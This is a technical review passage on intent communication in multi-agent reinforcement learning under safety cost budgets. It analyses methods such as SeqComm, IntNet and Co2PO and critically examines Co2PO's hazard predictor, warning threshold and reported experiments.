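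A single chain would put all the agents on one branch, but it is slow. If a message takes 20 milliseconds, ten robots in a chain need nine messages in succession, or 180 milliseconds, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 36 centimetres in that time. One leader with nine followers needs only 20 milliseconds, or 4 centimetres, but the followers don't receive one another's intentions. Liu and colleagues let the designer set a maximum depth. The program cuts off agents below it and reattaches them higher up, using the dependency weights to choose their new leaders. Lowering the limit saved considerable time, but setting it too low left almost no intention sharing.

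The order in which agents decide also affects what they learn. Suppose a van can pull over, brake or continue, and a car behind it can overtake or wait. Overtaking earns them 10 if the van pulls over and loses them 20 otherwise, while waiting always earns them 2. If the car decides first while the van is still choosing at random, overtaking loses 10 on average, so the car learns to wait. If the van decides first while the car is choosing at random, pulling over earns 6 on average and braking or continuing loses 9, so the van learns to pull over, and the car can then overtake safely.

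Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, found the same effect in a small game, where agents reached the best outcome when they decided in one order but usually got stuck in the reverse order. They prove that a team deciding in sequence improves steadily whatever the order, but it may settle on a poor outcome. In their system, SeqComm, the agents therefore negotiate the order at every step. Each agent uses a learned model of the environment to simulate several futures in which it decides first, and the agent with the highest predicted reward gets first place. The rest repeat the comparison for the remaining places. The agents then decide in that order, each telling the later ones which action it has actually chosen, and then all act at once.

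Ranking agents by reward would be questionable for safety. The agent with the most to gain from going first may also have the most dangerous plan, and SeqComm's ranking does not measure cost separately.

### Messages that cover several steps

An announced action covers one time step, which may be too short for a vehicle that takes several steps to stop. Kim and colleagues had their agents send a summary of an imagined trajectory, a short simulation of what the agent expects to see and do. The method works as follows:

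1. The agent predicts the other agents' actions from its own observation.
2. It predicts its next observation from those actions and its own.
3. It runs its policy on the predicted observation to get its next planned action, and repeats the process until the trajectory is five steps long.
4. An attention network compresses the trajectory into three or five numbers, depending on the task.

The message is a weighted sum, $m_i = \sum_h \alpha_h v_h$, where $v_h$ encodes step $h$ of the trajectory and the weights $\alpha_h$ depend on the messages the agent has just received. The other agents receive the message one time step later. By then, the first step of the trajectory, which describes what the sender had just seen and done, is in the past. That step received about a third of the weight in two predator-prey tests, so these messages mix intent with observation.

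The method earned more reward than four other communication schemes in hunting, navigation and traffic tasks, averaged over ten training runs. Kim and colleagues also tested agents that used their imagined trajectories but sent nothing. These agents did worse, so forecasting alone does not explain the gain.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined trajectory can differ from the true one, especially at the start of an episode, before any messages have arrived. In one example, an agent plans to go left, hears that another agent plans the same, and heads for the centre instead. The change is good coordination, but it means the plan the agent had already sent was wrong. Kim and colleagues expect such mismatches to shrink as an episode goes on, but they do not measure them.

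### The 2025 test of plans against emergent messages

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, compared planned messages with emergent ones, whose meaning the agents invent during training. Two agents had 200 steps to occupy two different goals on a grid, and each could see only objects within two cells. They earned 1 point for success, lost 0.1 when both stood on the same goal, and lost 0.01 for each step.

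In the planning version, the agent encodes its last four observations and its teammate's last message as a vector $z_t$. Its policy picks the real action from this vector. In parallel, the same policy picks a hypothetical action, and a learned transition network predicts the next vector:

$$\tilde a_{t+k} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_{t+k}), \qquad z_{t+k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W[z_{t+k}, \tilde a_{t+k}] + b\big).$$

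(ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) After three such steps, an attention network condenses the predicted vectors into eight symbols, each with eight possible values. In the emergent version, the policy outputs one bit alongside its action.

| Success rate | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Emergent message | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Planned message | 99.9% | 96.5% |

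These differences are very large, but they do not show that the plans caused them, because the planned message carries 24 bits and the emergent one only one. Hill and colleagues tried larger emergent messages, but almost all of those teams failed to learn, so extra capacity alone was not enough. They did not test eight symbols computed from the current vector $z_t$ without the three simulated steps, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of planning.

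The messages may also have contained percepts after all. Identifying a cell in the larger grid takes about 8 bits, so 24 bits are enough to give a teammate the locations of both goals. The training, as described, also never compares the predicted vectors with what happens next. The transition network learns only from the team's reward, whereas Kim and colleagues trained their predictors on the observations and actions that followed. The simulated steps could therefore usefully encode almost anything, including where the sender has been.

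The score of zero without messages is also suspicious. Agents that swept the grid in lanes five cells wide and stopped at the first free goal would finish well within 200 steps, so the team without messages failed to learn a task it could have done. Hill and colleagues do not report error bars or the number of training runs.

### Shared plans between vehicles

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) applies shared plans to simulated traffic. Before each action, vehicles exchange encoded observations and their action probabilities from the previous step, then their predicted action probabilities for the next two steps. A forecast of "60 per cent brake, 40 per cent hold speed" is harder to contradict than a commitment to one action, but the receiver has to prepare for both actions. Each vehicle also makes its forecast before it receives the others' forecasts, so its behaviour can still change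 afterwards.

With IntNet, all vehicles reached their destinations in 93.2 per cent of lane-merging test episodes, compared with 66.1 per cent for MAGIC, the best system that shared only observations, and 10.3 per cent without communication. At a junction the gap was smaller, with 89.7 per cent for IntNet and 75.4 per cent for MAGIC. With ten vehicles at the junction, 5.2 per cent of IntNet's episodes included a collision, compared with 15.4 per cent for IC3Net, another observation-sharing system. Parada and colleagues did not test IntNet without its forecasts, so some of its advantage may come from other components.

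IntNet's success in lane merging fell, and varied more between runs, when vehicles predicted more than two steps ahead. Kim and colleagues found that seven-step trajectories slowed training compared with three or five. Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the previous one. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time, a two-step plan is entirely right 81 per cent of the time and a six-step plan only 53 per cent. A vehicle that takes six steps to stop needs the later predictions, which are the least reliable.

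Receivers can also infer intentions themselves. *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to predict their teammates' actions from the observations they share. This avoids announcing plans that might be abandoned, but a receiver can still guess wrong.

### Fixed penalties in place of a safety budget

Liu, Ding, Kim, Hill, Parada and their colleagues trained their agents to maximize reward, with no safety budget. Most tasks in which failures mattered deducted a fixed penalty for failure, but the size of that penalty varied widely between tasks.

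| Task | Reward for a success | Penalty for a failure | Failures that one success offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint catch (Liu and colleagues) | 10 | 2 for a lone attempt | 5 |
| Traffic junction (Kim and colleagues) | 20 | 10 for a collision | 2 |
| Two goals (Hill and colleagues) | 1 | 0.1 for sharing a goal | 10 |
| Lane merging (Parada and colleagues) | 1 | 1 for a collision | 1 |
| Road junction (Parada and colleagues) | 1 | 5 for a collision | 0.2 |

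The size of the penalty determines how many failures a team trained this way will accept. If an operator allowed collisions in at most 1 per cent of episodes, IntNet would have exceeded that limit at the junction, where its collision rate was 1.1 per cent with four vehicles and 5.2 per cent with ten. Its training would not have adjusted the penalty to lower either rate.

These studies are therefore evidence about coordination, and applying them to safety is an inference. The inference is reasonable when a violation occurs because two agents choose at the same moment, which is a cause of both lone catch attempts and doorway collisions. It is weaker when acting safely reduces reward, because none of these experiments tested whether agents would use an accurate message to stay within a limit at the expense of their task.

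Patel and Truong test intent messages under an explicit cost budget. In Co2PO, agents that predict a hazard can write their state, their intention and a yield signal on a shared blackboard. Agents choose their actions only after reading one another's messages, so an agent's action can differ from the intention it announced.

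## How Co2PO predicts hazards and broadcasts intent

Co2PO, which Patel and Truong released as a preprint in February 2026, adds messages between agents to a penalty method. Its agents rarely send them. An agent sends a message only when one of its networks, the hazard predictor, estimates that cost is likely within the next few steps. It posts the message to a blackboard, a shared memory that all agents can read.

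One time step runs as follows:

1. Each agent $i$ feeds its own observation $o_t^i$ to its hazard predictor, which returns a probability $p_t^i$ of cost in the near future.
2. If $p_t^i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the agent writes an entry on the blackboard.
3. Each agent retrieves up to $k$ entries that resemble its own situation. Patel and Truong set $k = 3$. The retrieved entries form its context $m_t^i$.
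4. Each agent chooses its action from $\pi_i(a^i \mid o_t^i, m_t^i)$.

Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and two robots are nearing a crossing. Robot 1 estimates a hazard probability of 0.30 and robot 2 estimates 0.04. Robot 1 writes an entry, and robot 2 reads it and can brake. Robot 2 writes no entry, so robot 1 learns nothing about it. For this step, information flows in one direction, as in the leader-follower forest, but robot 1 has not yet committed to an action.

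### What a message contains

Each entry has four fields.

| Field | What it should convey | What training checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| State summary | The sender's situation, in compressed form | Nothing directly |
| Intent vector | Where the sender plans to move | Nothing directly |
| Yield flag | Whether the sender will give way | Nothing directly |
| Hazard probability | The chance of cost within the next few steps | Whether cost followed |

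Only the intent vector and the yield flag concern what the sender plans to do. The state summary is an observation message. The hazard probability forecasts an outcome, so robot 2 learns from a value of 0.30 that there is a risk of a hazard, but not which way robot 1 will go.

### The look-ahead label

To train the hazard predictor, the program goes back over each batch of experience and marks the steps that came shortly before a cost:

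$$h_t^i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_{t+j}^i > \delta \text{ for some } j \in \{0, 1, \dots, H\},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$H$ is the look-ahead length and $\delta$ is the smallest cost that counts as a hazard. Patel and Truong use $H = 8$ and $\delta = 0.1$. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 only at step 40, steps 32 to 40 are labelled 1. With $H = 0$, only step 40 would be labelled 1, and the predictor would learn to recognise a violation as it happens.

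The usual loss for a yes-or-no forecast of this kind is

$$L_{\text{haz}} = -h \log p - (1-h)\log(1-p).$$

If a cost follows, a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 and a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. The average loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency, so if a cost follows an observation 30 per cent of the time, the best forecast is 0.30.

The cost critic also accounts for future costs. With the discount of 0.96 that Patel and Truong use, a cost eight steps away still has 72 per cent of its full weight. But the agents don't have the critic when they act, so the hazard predictor gives them a rough forecast to use during the episode.

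### Retrieval by similarity

The program compares an agent's query vector $q$ with the vector $e$ of each entry by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q^\top e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The agent retrieves the entries with the highest scores.

The entries most similar to a robot's query are not always the most relevant. A robot approaching a blind corner may have almost the same view as the robot behind it in the aisle, but a quite different view from the robot it is about to hit. If its query is $(1, 0)$, an entry of $(0.9, 0.1)$ from the robot behind scores 0.99, while an entry of $(-0.2, 1)$ from the robot around the corner scores $-0.20$. Training could arrange the vectors so that robots on a collision course score highly, but only if the training signal reaches the vectors. Cosine similarity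 also ignores the vectors' lengths, and the hazard probability doesn't affect the ranking unless the vectors happen to encode it.

Patel and Truong's experiments hardly test this part of the design. Four of their seven tasks divide the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. These tasks are labeled 2x3, 2x4, 4x2 and 6x1, where the first number is the number of agents and the second is the number of joints each agent controls, according to *MaMuJoCo (Multi-Agent MuJoCo)*, Farama's documentation of the underlying simulator. The other three tasks have two agents. If the blackboard holds only the current step's entries and agents skip their own, three retrievals cover all of an agent's teammates in every task except the one with six agents.

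### Every term of the actor loss

The actor is the part of an agent that chooses actions. With Patel and Truong's settings, its training minimises

$$L_{\text{actor}} = L_{\text{clip}}(A_R - \lambda A_C) + 0.5\,L_{\text{haz}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{write}} - 0\cdot\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

$L_{\text{clip}}$ is the same clipped policy loss that MAPPO-Lagrangian uses, with the same combined advantage and 20 per cent clip. $L_{\text{haz}}$ trains the hazard predictor. $L_{\text{write}}$ is a small penalty for writing, which adds only 0.001 to the loss if an agent writes at every step. The last term, the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, measures how random the policy is. Many algorithms reward randomness to encourage exploration, but here the term has a weight of zero.

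Co2PO keeps the central critics and the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier starts at 0.1 and has a step size of 0.0005, so a batch that is 20 units over the budget of 25 raises it by 0.01. Like other Lagrangian methods, Co2PO can be slow to correct a violation and can then overshoot.

The hazard forecast does not directly affect this penalty. A robot that predicts a collision with a probability of 0.9 is not penalised for the prediction, and it can keep driving because Co2PO has no rule that overrides a dangerous action. The robot writes a warning, and safety then depends on whether the policies have learnt to respond.

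### How widespread danger suppresses warnings

Patel and Truong want agents to write selectively, so the program adjusts the threshold towards a target write rate:

$$\tau \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\tau + 0.05\,(\bar{w} - 0.05),\; 0.05,\; 0.95\big).$$

The smoothed write rate $\bar{w}$ is a running average of how often agents write. The 0.05 inside the bracket is the target write rate, the 0.05 in front of it is the step size, and the clip keeps the threshold between 0.05 and 0.95.

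The threshold starts at 0.10. If agents send warnings a quarter of the time, it rises by $0.05 \times (0.25 - 0.05) = 0.01$ a step and reaches 0.50 after 40 steps. An agent that estimates a 40 per cent chance of cost would send a warning at the start of this period but not at the end. Its own danger hasn't changed, but its teammates were also in danger, and their warnings helped raise the threshold.

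The threshold falls more slowly than it rises. Even if no agent writes, it falls by only $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ a step, so it takes 160 steps to drop from 0.50 to 0.10. If every agent writes at every step, it takes nine steps to rise from 0.10 to 0.50.

Suppose every robot in a crowded aisle estimates a hazard probability of 0.40 at every step. Ignoring smoothing, the threshold soon climbs past 0.40 and all the robots stop writing. The threshold then drifts down to just below 0.40, at which point they all write at once, push it up by 0.0475 and stay silent for the next 19 steps. This meets the controller's 5 per cent target exactly, even though every robot would benefit from knowing its neighbours' plans at every step. Smoothing would change the timing of the writes but not the target.

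Like the multiplier, the warning threshold adds up past errors, but it works in the opposite direction. A run of violations increases the multiplier's penalty on cost, while a run of predicted violations raises the threshold, making warnings harder to trigger.

A team that stays within its cost budget can also run short of messages. In the tasks where several agents control one robot's joints, an unsafe step costs 1, so a budget of 25 permits 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If those steps are far apart, each one produces nine positive labels, or 225 in all. The target allows each agent about 50 messages, which is enough for two warnings before every violation. But the threshold selects the steps with the highest probabilities, usually the last ones before a violation, rather than spreading the messages out.

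A higher threshold also delays the warning. Suppose a robot's estimate is 0.15 eight steps before a collision, 0.30 five steps before and 0.60 two steps before. At a threshold of 0.10 its teammates have eight steps to react, and at 0.50 they have two.

### When successful warnings remove themselves

The labels record the costs that agents incurred under their current policies, after any benefit from messages, rather than the costs they would have incurred without messages. This creates a problem at a blind corner, where the robot's observation is the same whether or not a partner is coming.

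Suppose silent robots collide in 25 per cent of approaches and robots that exchange messages never collide. At first, a well-trained predictor returns 0.25 on every approach. This is above a threshold of 0.05, so the robots exchange messages every time and the collisions stop. The new labels are all 0, so the predictor's estimate falls. Once it drops below 0.05, the robots stop exchanging messages and begin to collide again.

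If the robots write on a fraction $w$ of approaches, they collide on a fraction $0.25(1-w)$ of all approaches. The estimate stays near the threshold, so the collision rate does too. At a threshold of 0.05, the robots write on 80 per cent of approaches and collide on 5 per cent. At 0.10, they write on 60 per cent and collide on 10 per cent.

The threshold can't go below 0.05, so if the predictor is accurate, warnings alone can't bring the collision rate at this corner much below 5 per cent of approaches. The penalty can reduce the rate further if the robots learn from it to brake whenever the blackboard is empty. But then they also brake when nobody is coming, an excess of caution that messages should make unnecessary.

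The example is invented and assumes that neither robot can see the danger. A robot that can see a partner approaching will keep predicting a hazard as long as some of these encounters end in a safety violation. But hidden partners are the main reason to send intent messages. One remedy would be to train the predictor on episodes with the blackboard switched off, so that the labels reflect how dangerous the corner is without warnings.

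### Whether the intent vector describes an intention

The loss has no term that compares the intent vector with the sender's action, and none that requires an agent to give way when it raises its yield flag. The meaning the two fields acquire depends on a detail that the preprint leaves out.

During an episode, the program saves each agent's observation, context and action. The policy update later recalculates the probability of each saved action. If the update treats the saved context as fixed numbers, nothing trains the part of the sender's network that produces the intent vector, so that part would keep its random starting weights. A receiver could still learn to interpret the vector, because even a random network gives different outputs for different inputs, but the vector would amount to a scrambled second copy of the state summary.

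If the correction passes back through the context to the sender, the sender will learn to fill the fields with whatever improves the receivers' actions, which might be its next move or the location of an obstacle. A raised yield flag could come to mean "I am going first" without hurting the team's performance, because the receivers would have learnt the same code.

An arbitrary code does no harm within a team that trained together, but it causes problems when an operator reads the blackboard to find out why two robots collided, or replaces one robot with another from a different training run. To make the fields match their names, a designer could add a loss that penalizes the difference between the announced move and the actual one, much as Kim and colleagues trained their agents' predictors on the actions that followed.

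The decision to write raises a similar question about training. Because the threshold is hard, a tiny change in the hazard probability almost never changes the decision, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient training can't learn from it. Some systems use a straight-through estimator, which makes a hard choice when the agent acts but uses the slope of a smooth curve during training. Patel and Truong don't say whether they use one, and only the training code could show whether they do.

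Without such a device, an agent cannot learn from reward when to write. It writes when it predicts cost for itself, whether or not anyone can use the message. For example, a robot about to reverse out of a bay into a partner's path doesn't write if its own observation looks safe, even though the partner needs to know its plan. The penalty for writing wouldn't correct this. If it acted through the hazard probability, it would lower the best forecast by at most 0.0005, and if it acted on the hard decision, it would have no gradient either.

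### Writing before reading

Agents write their entries before reading anyone else's, so message mismatch is possible, as it is in DeCOM. Unlike DeCOM, Co2PO doesn't limit how far the final action can move from the announced one. Agents also have no second round to announce a change.

If two robots at a crossing both write that they will go, the yield flag could break the tie, but only if exactly one of them raises it. Each robot sets its flag before it knows whether the other has raised one, so two robots with the same policy and mirror-image views compute the same flag unless the choice is partly random.

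### What silence means

An empty blackboard is harder to interpret than a message. It could mean that the other robots are safe, that one of them missed a hazard, or that one recognised a hazard but the threshold was too high for it to send a warning.

Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps and 100 of them come shortly before a cost. At a low threshold, it writes to the blackboard on 80 of those 100 steps and never gives a false alarm. Of the 920 steps on which it writes nothing, 20 precede a cost, so the risk on a silent step is 2.2 per cent. If the controller raises the threshold until the robot writes on only 50 steps, then 50 of the 950 silent steps precede a cost, and the risk rises to 5.3 per cent. The receiver sees the same empty blackboard at either threshold, so it could judge the risk better if its input included the current threshold.

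At the doorway, the robots avoided collisions despite lost messages only when robot 1 reported in every encounter and robot 2 waited whenever it received no report. Co2PO cannot use this scheme because its target write rate is 5 per cent, so agents that always waited when they received nothing would hardly move.

### What the labels demand of an environment

The hazard label requires a cost value at every step, and nonzero costs must occur often enough to learn from. Patel and Truong train for 3 million steps, or 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If a collision produces a cost only at the moment of impact and happens once in 1,000 episodes, training will contain about three collisions. An agent involved in all of them would get 27 positive labels among 3 million, so a predictor that always returned almost zero would be right nearly every time.

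The label is also a poor guide to when a warning would be useful if costs are frequent, because too many steps are labelled positive. If 5 per cent of steps incur a cost, independently of one another, then with $H = 8$ about 37 per cent of steps have a positive label. At 20 per cent the figure is 87 per cent. The controller then has to hold back most of the warnings anyway.

The hazard threshold $\delta$ has to suit the scale of the costs. In the tasks that limit a robot's speed, any $\delta$ from 0 up to just below 1 produces the same labels, because Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation defines the cost as 1 when the robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 otherwise. The limit is half the top speed of a robot trained without constraints, and the *Safe Multi-Agent* documentation extends such limits to robots with several controllers.

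The choice matters when costs are graded. Suppose an environment assigns a cost of 0.05 for each step that a robot spends slightly too close to another. After 500 such steps, the robot has used up a budget of 25, but the predictor has received no positive labels at $\delta = 0.1$. Team size can also matter. If a designer applied the threshold to the team's average cost, a collision between two robots would get a positive label in a team of ten, where it adds 0.2 to the average, but not in a team of twenty, where it adds exactly 0.1.

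The look-ahead length $H$ is measured in steps, so the warning time it gives depends on how long each step lasts. A robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the robot covers only 1.6 metres in eight steps, so even the earliest warning comes too late. If a step lasts half a second, it covers 8 metres. The designer therefore has to choose $H$ for the slowest-braking machine in the fleet, and a longer window makes more of the labels positive.

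Patel and Truong acknowledge that dense costs and a stable threshold may not be available in other domains. They suggest learning from sparse events, using predictors that estimate their own uncertainty, or generating hazards with a model of the environment.

Even with suitable costs, the predictor can only warn of hazards that incur a cost in the environment. In the speed-limit tasks, as *Safety-Gymnasium* explains, the agents control different segments of one body. They all exceed the limit together, and if the body's speed is among their observations, each can anticipate the violation without a message. It is also unclear how an agent that controls a hind leg would give way to the others.

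Separate robots appear only in the navigation tasks, where two four-legged robots each head for a goal of their own colour. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* documentation, the easiest level has no costs. Every hazard label is therefore 0, so a trained predictor's estimates should fall below the minimum threshold and the blackboard should stay empty. At the next level, the robots are supposed to avoid colliding with each other, but the listed costs cover only hazardous areas of the floor. The listed sensors detect goals, hazards and vases but not the other robot. A message about the partner's next move could therefore prevent a collision that neither robot can sense in advance. But if the environment applies only the listed costs, the predictor never learns to send a message for that reason.

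## What the Co2PO experiments show

Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on seven simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Four are velocity tasks, in which two, four or six agents control the joints of one robot that must stay below a speed limit. The other three are navigation tasks for two four-legged robots, at difficulty levels 0, 1 and 2. Each method trained for 3 million steps per task, with three random seeds. The budget was 25 per episode, which on the velocity tasks allows 25 speeding steps out of 1,000.

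The comparison includes MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which are designed to limit cost, and MAPPO and HAPPO, which do not account for it. All four come from SafePO, the benchmark's algorithm library.

### Return and cost on the velocity tasks

Co2PO had the highest feasible return on all four velocity tasks. Its mean was 1,709, about 7 per cent more than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,593. HAPPO averaged 1,023, MAPPO 866 and MACPO 738. HAPPO and MAPPO, which are unconstrained, scored low on this measure because their agents learned to run too fast to comply, so only their slower checkpoints counted.

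| Velocity task | Method | Feasible return | Final cost | Violation rate | Steps to feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2 agents | Co2PO | 2,054 | 15.17 | 0.30 | 1,704,000 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,904 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 16,000 |
| Ant, 2 agents | Co2PO | 1,418 | 13.82 | 0.45 | 2,810,667 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,315 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 16,000 |
| Ant, 4 agents | Co2PO | 1,468 | 11.34 | 0.42 | 2,528,000 |
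| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,374 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 16,000 |
| Cheetah, 6 agents | Co2PO | 1,894 | 8.85 | 0.29 | 1,614,667 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,778 | 2.19 | 0.00 | 16,000 |

With only three runs per method, none of the four gaps in return is significant at the 5 per cent level on its own. But all four favour Co2PO by a similar percentage, and the average gap is about four to five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the advantage.

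At the last checkpoint, rather than the best compliant one, Co2PO led by only 4 per cent on both the four-agent ant and the six-agent cheetah, and by 7 per cent on the two-agent cheetah. It led by 28 per cent on the two-agent ant, mainly because MAPPO-Lagrangian's return had fallen from its best of 1,315 to 1,038.

Co2PO's trained teams stayed within the budget on average, although their final costs varied a lot between runs. The highest mean final cost was 15.17, on the two-agent cheetah, with a standard deviation of 6.46. With that mean and standard deviation, none of the three runs could have had a final cost above about 24.3, so all three finished within the budget. The same calculation gives lower maximums for the other tasks.

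The teams took a long time to comply with the cost budget. The preprint does not define "time-to-feasible", but it probably means the point after which cost stays within the budget. It cannot mean the first checkpoint within the budget, because MAPPO has a feasible return on every velocity task but no time-to-feasible. MAPPO-Lagrangian's time of 16,000 steps equals one episode in each of the 16 parallel simulators, so the method probably complied from the first evaluation, when its robot could hardly run.

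On this reading, Co2PO went over budget and did not come back within it for good until 54 to 94 per cent of the way through training. Patel and Truong describe the violations as confined to early training, which does not fit these figures.

The violation rate also needs care. Patel and Truong discuss violation statistics "at convergence", but their rates must include earlier checkpoints. On the six-agent cheetah, MAPPO has a violation rate of 0.76 and a final cost of 805.90. A compliant episode costs at most 25 and any episode at most 1,000, so a rate of 0.76 at the last checkpoint would allow a mean of no more than

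$$0.76 \times 1000 + 0.24 \times 25 = 766.$$

Co2PO's rates of 0.29 to 0.45 therefore probably cover all of training. The preprint does not report how often the teams exceed the budget once trained. A mean cost of 15.17 could mean anything from no violations to violations in 61 per cent of episodes.

### Differences in tuning

Co2PO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both use a Lagrange multiplier, but with very different settings.

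| Setting | Co2PO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Actor learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00009 |
| Initial multiplier | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |

The actor learning rate controls how far each training step moves the policy. Co2PO's rate is 0.0005, more than five times that of the MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline. Patel and Truong say they used SafePO's standard settings where available, but the paper that introduced *Safety-Gymnasium* also lists 0.0005 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Either SafePO's code differs from that paper or the baseline's rate was unusually low.

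That paper also lists an initial multiplier of 0.00001 and a step size of 0.78, the reverse of Patel and Truong's values. The two numbers are probably swapped, because with a step size of 0.78, a single batch 20 units over budget would raise the multiplier by 15.6.

By a rough calculation, MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier settings could keep a penalty on speeding throughout training, even when the agents use almost none of their cost budget. If the program updates the multiplier once every 16,000 steps, or about 187 times in all, and the team incurs almost no cost, the multiplier falls by 0.00025 per update and ends at about 0.73. With ten times as many updates, it would still end at about 0.31.

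Co2PO's multiplier falls by 0.0125 per update under the same conditions and reaches zero after eight updates. Its agents then train on reward alone until the robot runs fast enough to exceed the budget, when the multiplier starts to rise. This could produce fast early learning, a high peak cost and late compliance even without messages.

*Safety-Gymnasium* describes the same trade-off in its advice on setting the initial multiplier. A high value makes exploration safer but may hinder the task, while a low one delays the discovery of safe policies.

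### What happened without the blackboard

The best evidence that the messages help comes from an ablation, an experiment that retrains a system without one of its parts. Patel and Truong ran three ablations on the two-agent cheetah and the four-agent ant.

| Version | Feasible return, cheetah | Feasible return, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Full Co2PO | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No blackboard | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Every agent writes at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
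| No hazard loss | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, for comparison | 1,904 | 1,374 |

Without the blackboard, feasible return fell by 7 per cent on both tasks, to almost exactly MAPPO-Lagrangian's level. This version kept Co2PO's learning rate and multiplier settings, so those settings alone did not raise feasible return. The result suggests that the messages helped, though it comes from only three runs per version on two tasks.

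The result does not show which part of the message helped. Shmueli and Shperberg explain that each agent in these tasks observes only the joints it controls. A teammate's state summary can supply joint positions that the receiver cannot observe, and a controller for the front legs could use them to coordinate with the hind legs even if no agent shared its plan.

One could test the intent messages by replacing only the intent vector and yield flag with zeros and retraining the team, but Patel and Truong do not report such a test. Shmueli and Shperberg removed messages on similar tasks, but those messages described past actions rather than plans.

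### Constant messages and untrained warnings

When every agent wrote to the blackboard at every step, feasible return on the cheetah was about the same as with no blackboard, and on the ant it was 81 points lower. Patel and Truong suggest that constant writing adds noise to what the agents read.

The constant messages contain everything in the selective ones, including the hazard probability, so a perfect learner could ignore the unhelpful messages and do at least as well. The worse performance therefore probably reflects how hard it is to learn from mostly routine messages in 3 million steps. Selective writing may also make messages easier to use, because receiving one is a warning.

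Removing the hazard loss leaves the blackboard in place but stops training the hazard predictor to forecast costs. On the cheetah, feasible return fell to 1,936 and final cost rose to 23.1, just within the budget. On the ant, feasible return fell to 566 and final cost rose to 28.2, with a standard deviation of 21.9.

A lack of useful warnings cannot by itself explain the result on the ant, since the team with no blackboard had no warnings either and earned 1,365. Badly timed messages may have disrupted learning. The hazard loss may also help train the network that writes the rest of the message, so removing it could worsen the messages' contents as well as their timing.

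The ant may also have run better than the figure of 566 suggests, because a team that learned to run well but broke the speed limit would keep only the score from its slower, earlier checkpoints. The ablation table does not give the ant's final return, which would show whether it ran poorly or kept speeding.

### How far ahead to predict

Patel and Truong also varied the look-ahead length $H$, the number of future steps the hazard label covers. The figures below are averages over the four velocity tasks at the last checkpoint.

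| Look-ahead length | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,608 | 19.34 |
| 3 | 1,622 | 12.30 |
| 5 | 1,640 | 16.32 |
| 8 | 1,644 | 9.42 |

Extending the look-ahead from $H = 0$ (no advance warning) to $H = 8$ cut cost by about half but made little difference to reward. The team earned 98 per cent as much return with $H = 0$ as with $H = 8$.

The preprint gives no standard deviations for this test. If the runs varied as much as those in the main experiment, the fall from 19.34 to 9.42 is probably real, but the rise between three and five steps could be due to chance. All four versions kept the average cost within the budget, so early warning seems to have reduced cost without being needed to meet the budget.

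### Several controllers in one body

The agents in the velocity tasks control different parts of a single robot. If the front and hind legs each push a little harder, the robot may exceed the speed limit even though neither change alone would have been enough. Patel and Truong instead say the tasks demand coordination because the agents share a space and can disturb one another's motion.

A robot exceeding its speed limit fits the definition of a joint violation, but this is much easier to correct than a collision. Any of the robot's controllers can help slow it by pushing less on the next step. Two robots that enter a doorway together cannot undo the crash one step later. They also have to decide which goes first, which the controllers of a single robot do not. These tasks therefore cannot show whether separate robots learn to avoid each other.

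The results also don't support the claim that Co2PO helps more where coordination matters more. Its gains in feasible return over MAPPO-Lagrangian were 7.8 and 6.8 per cent on the two ant tasks, and 7.9 and 6.5 per cent on the two cheetah tasks. In absolute terms, the gains were larger on the cheetah. Patel and Truong nonetheless say that the largest improvements came on the ant and that the gains on the cheetah were more modest. The four- and six-agent teams gained slightly less than the two-agent teams, although the differences are too small to suggest a trend.

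### The navigation tasks

The robots in the navigation tasks have separate bodies, so these tasks are closer to the crossing and the doorway. The table shows feasible return at level 0. No method had a feasible checkpoint at level 1 or 2, so the figures for those levels are from the last checkpoint.

| Method | Level 0 return | Level 1 return | Level 1 cost | Level 2 return | Level 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
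| MAPPO | 3.38 | 1.66 | 78.21 | 1.60 | 83.46 |
| HAPPO | 13 | 8.84 | 47.38 | 3.72 | 86.57 |
| MACPO | 0.69 | −0.12 | 76.46 | −0.07 | 59.42 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.09 | 1.93 | 56.30 | 1.17 | 76.27 |
| Co2PO | 10 | 2.59 | 78.77 | 1.11 | 71.27 |

At level 0, every method recorded zero cost throughout training. Patel and Truong cite Co2PO's lead of 2.91 over MAPPO-Lagrangian as evidence that Co2PO works well when coordination is important. But a trained hazard predictor should leave the blackboard empty at this level, so the messages are unlikely to explain the lead unless they helped early in training.

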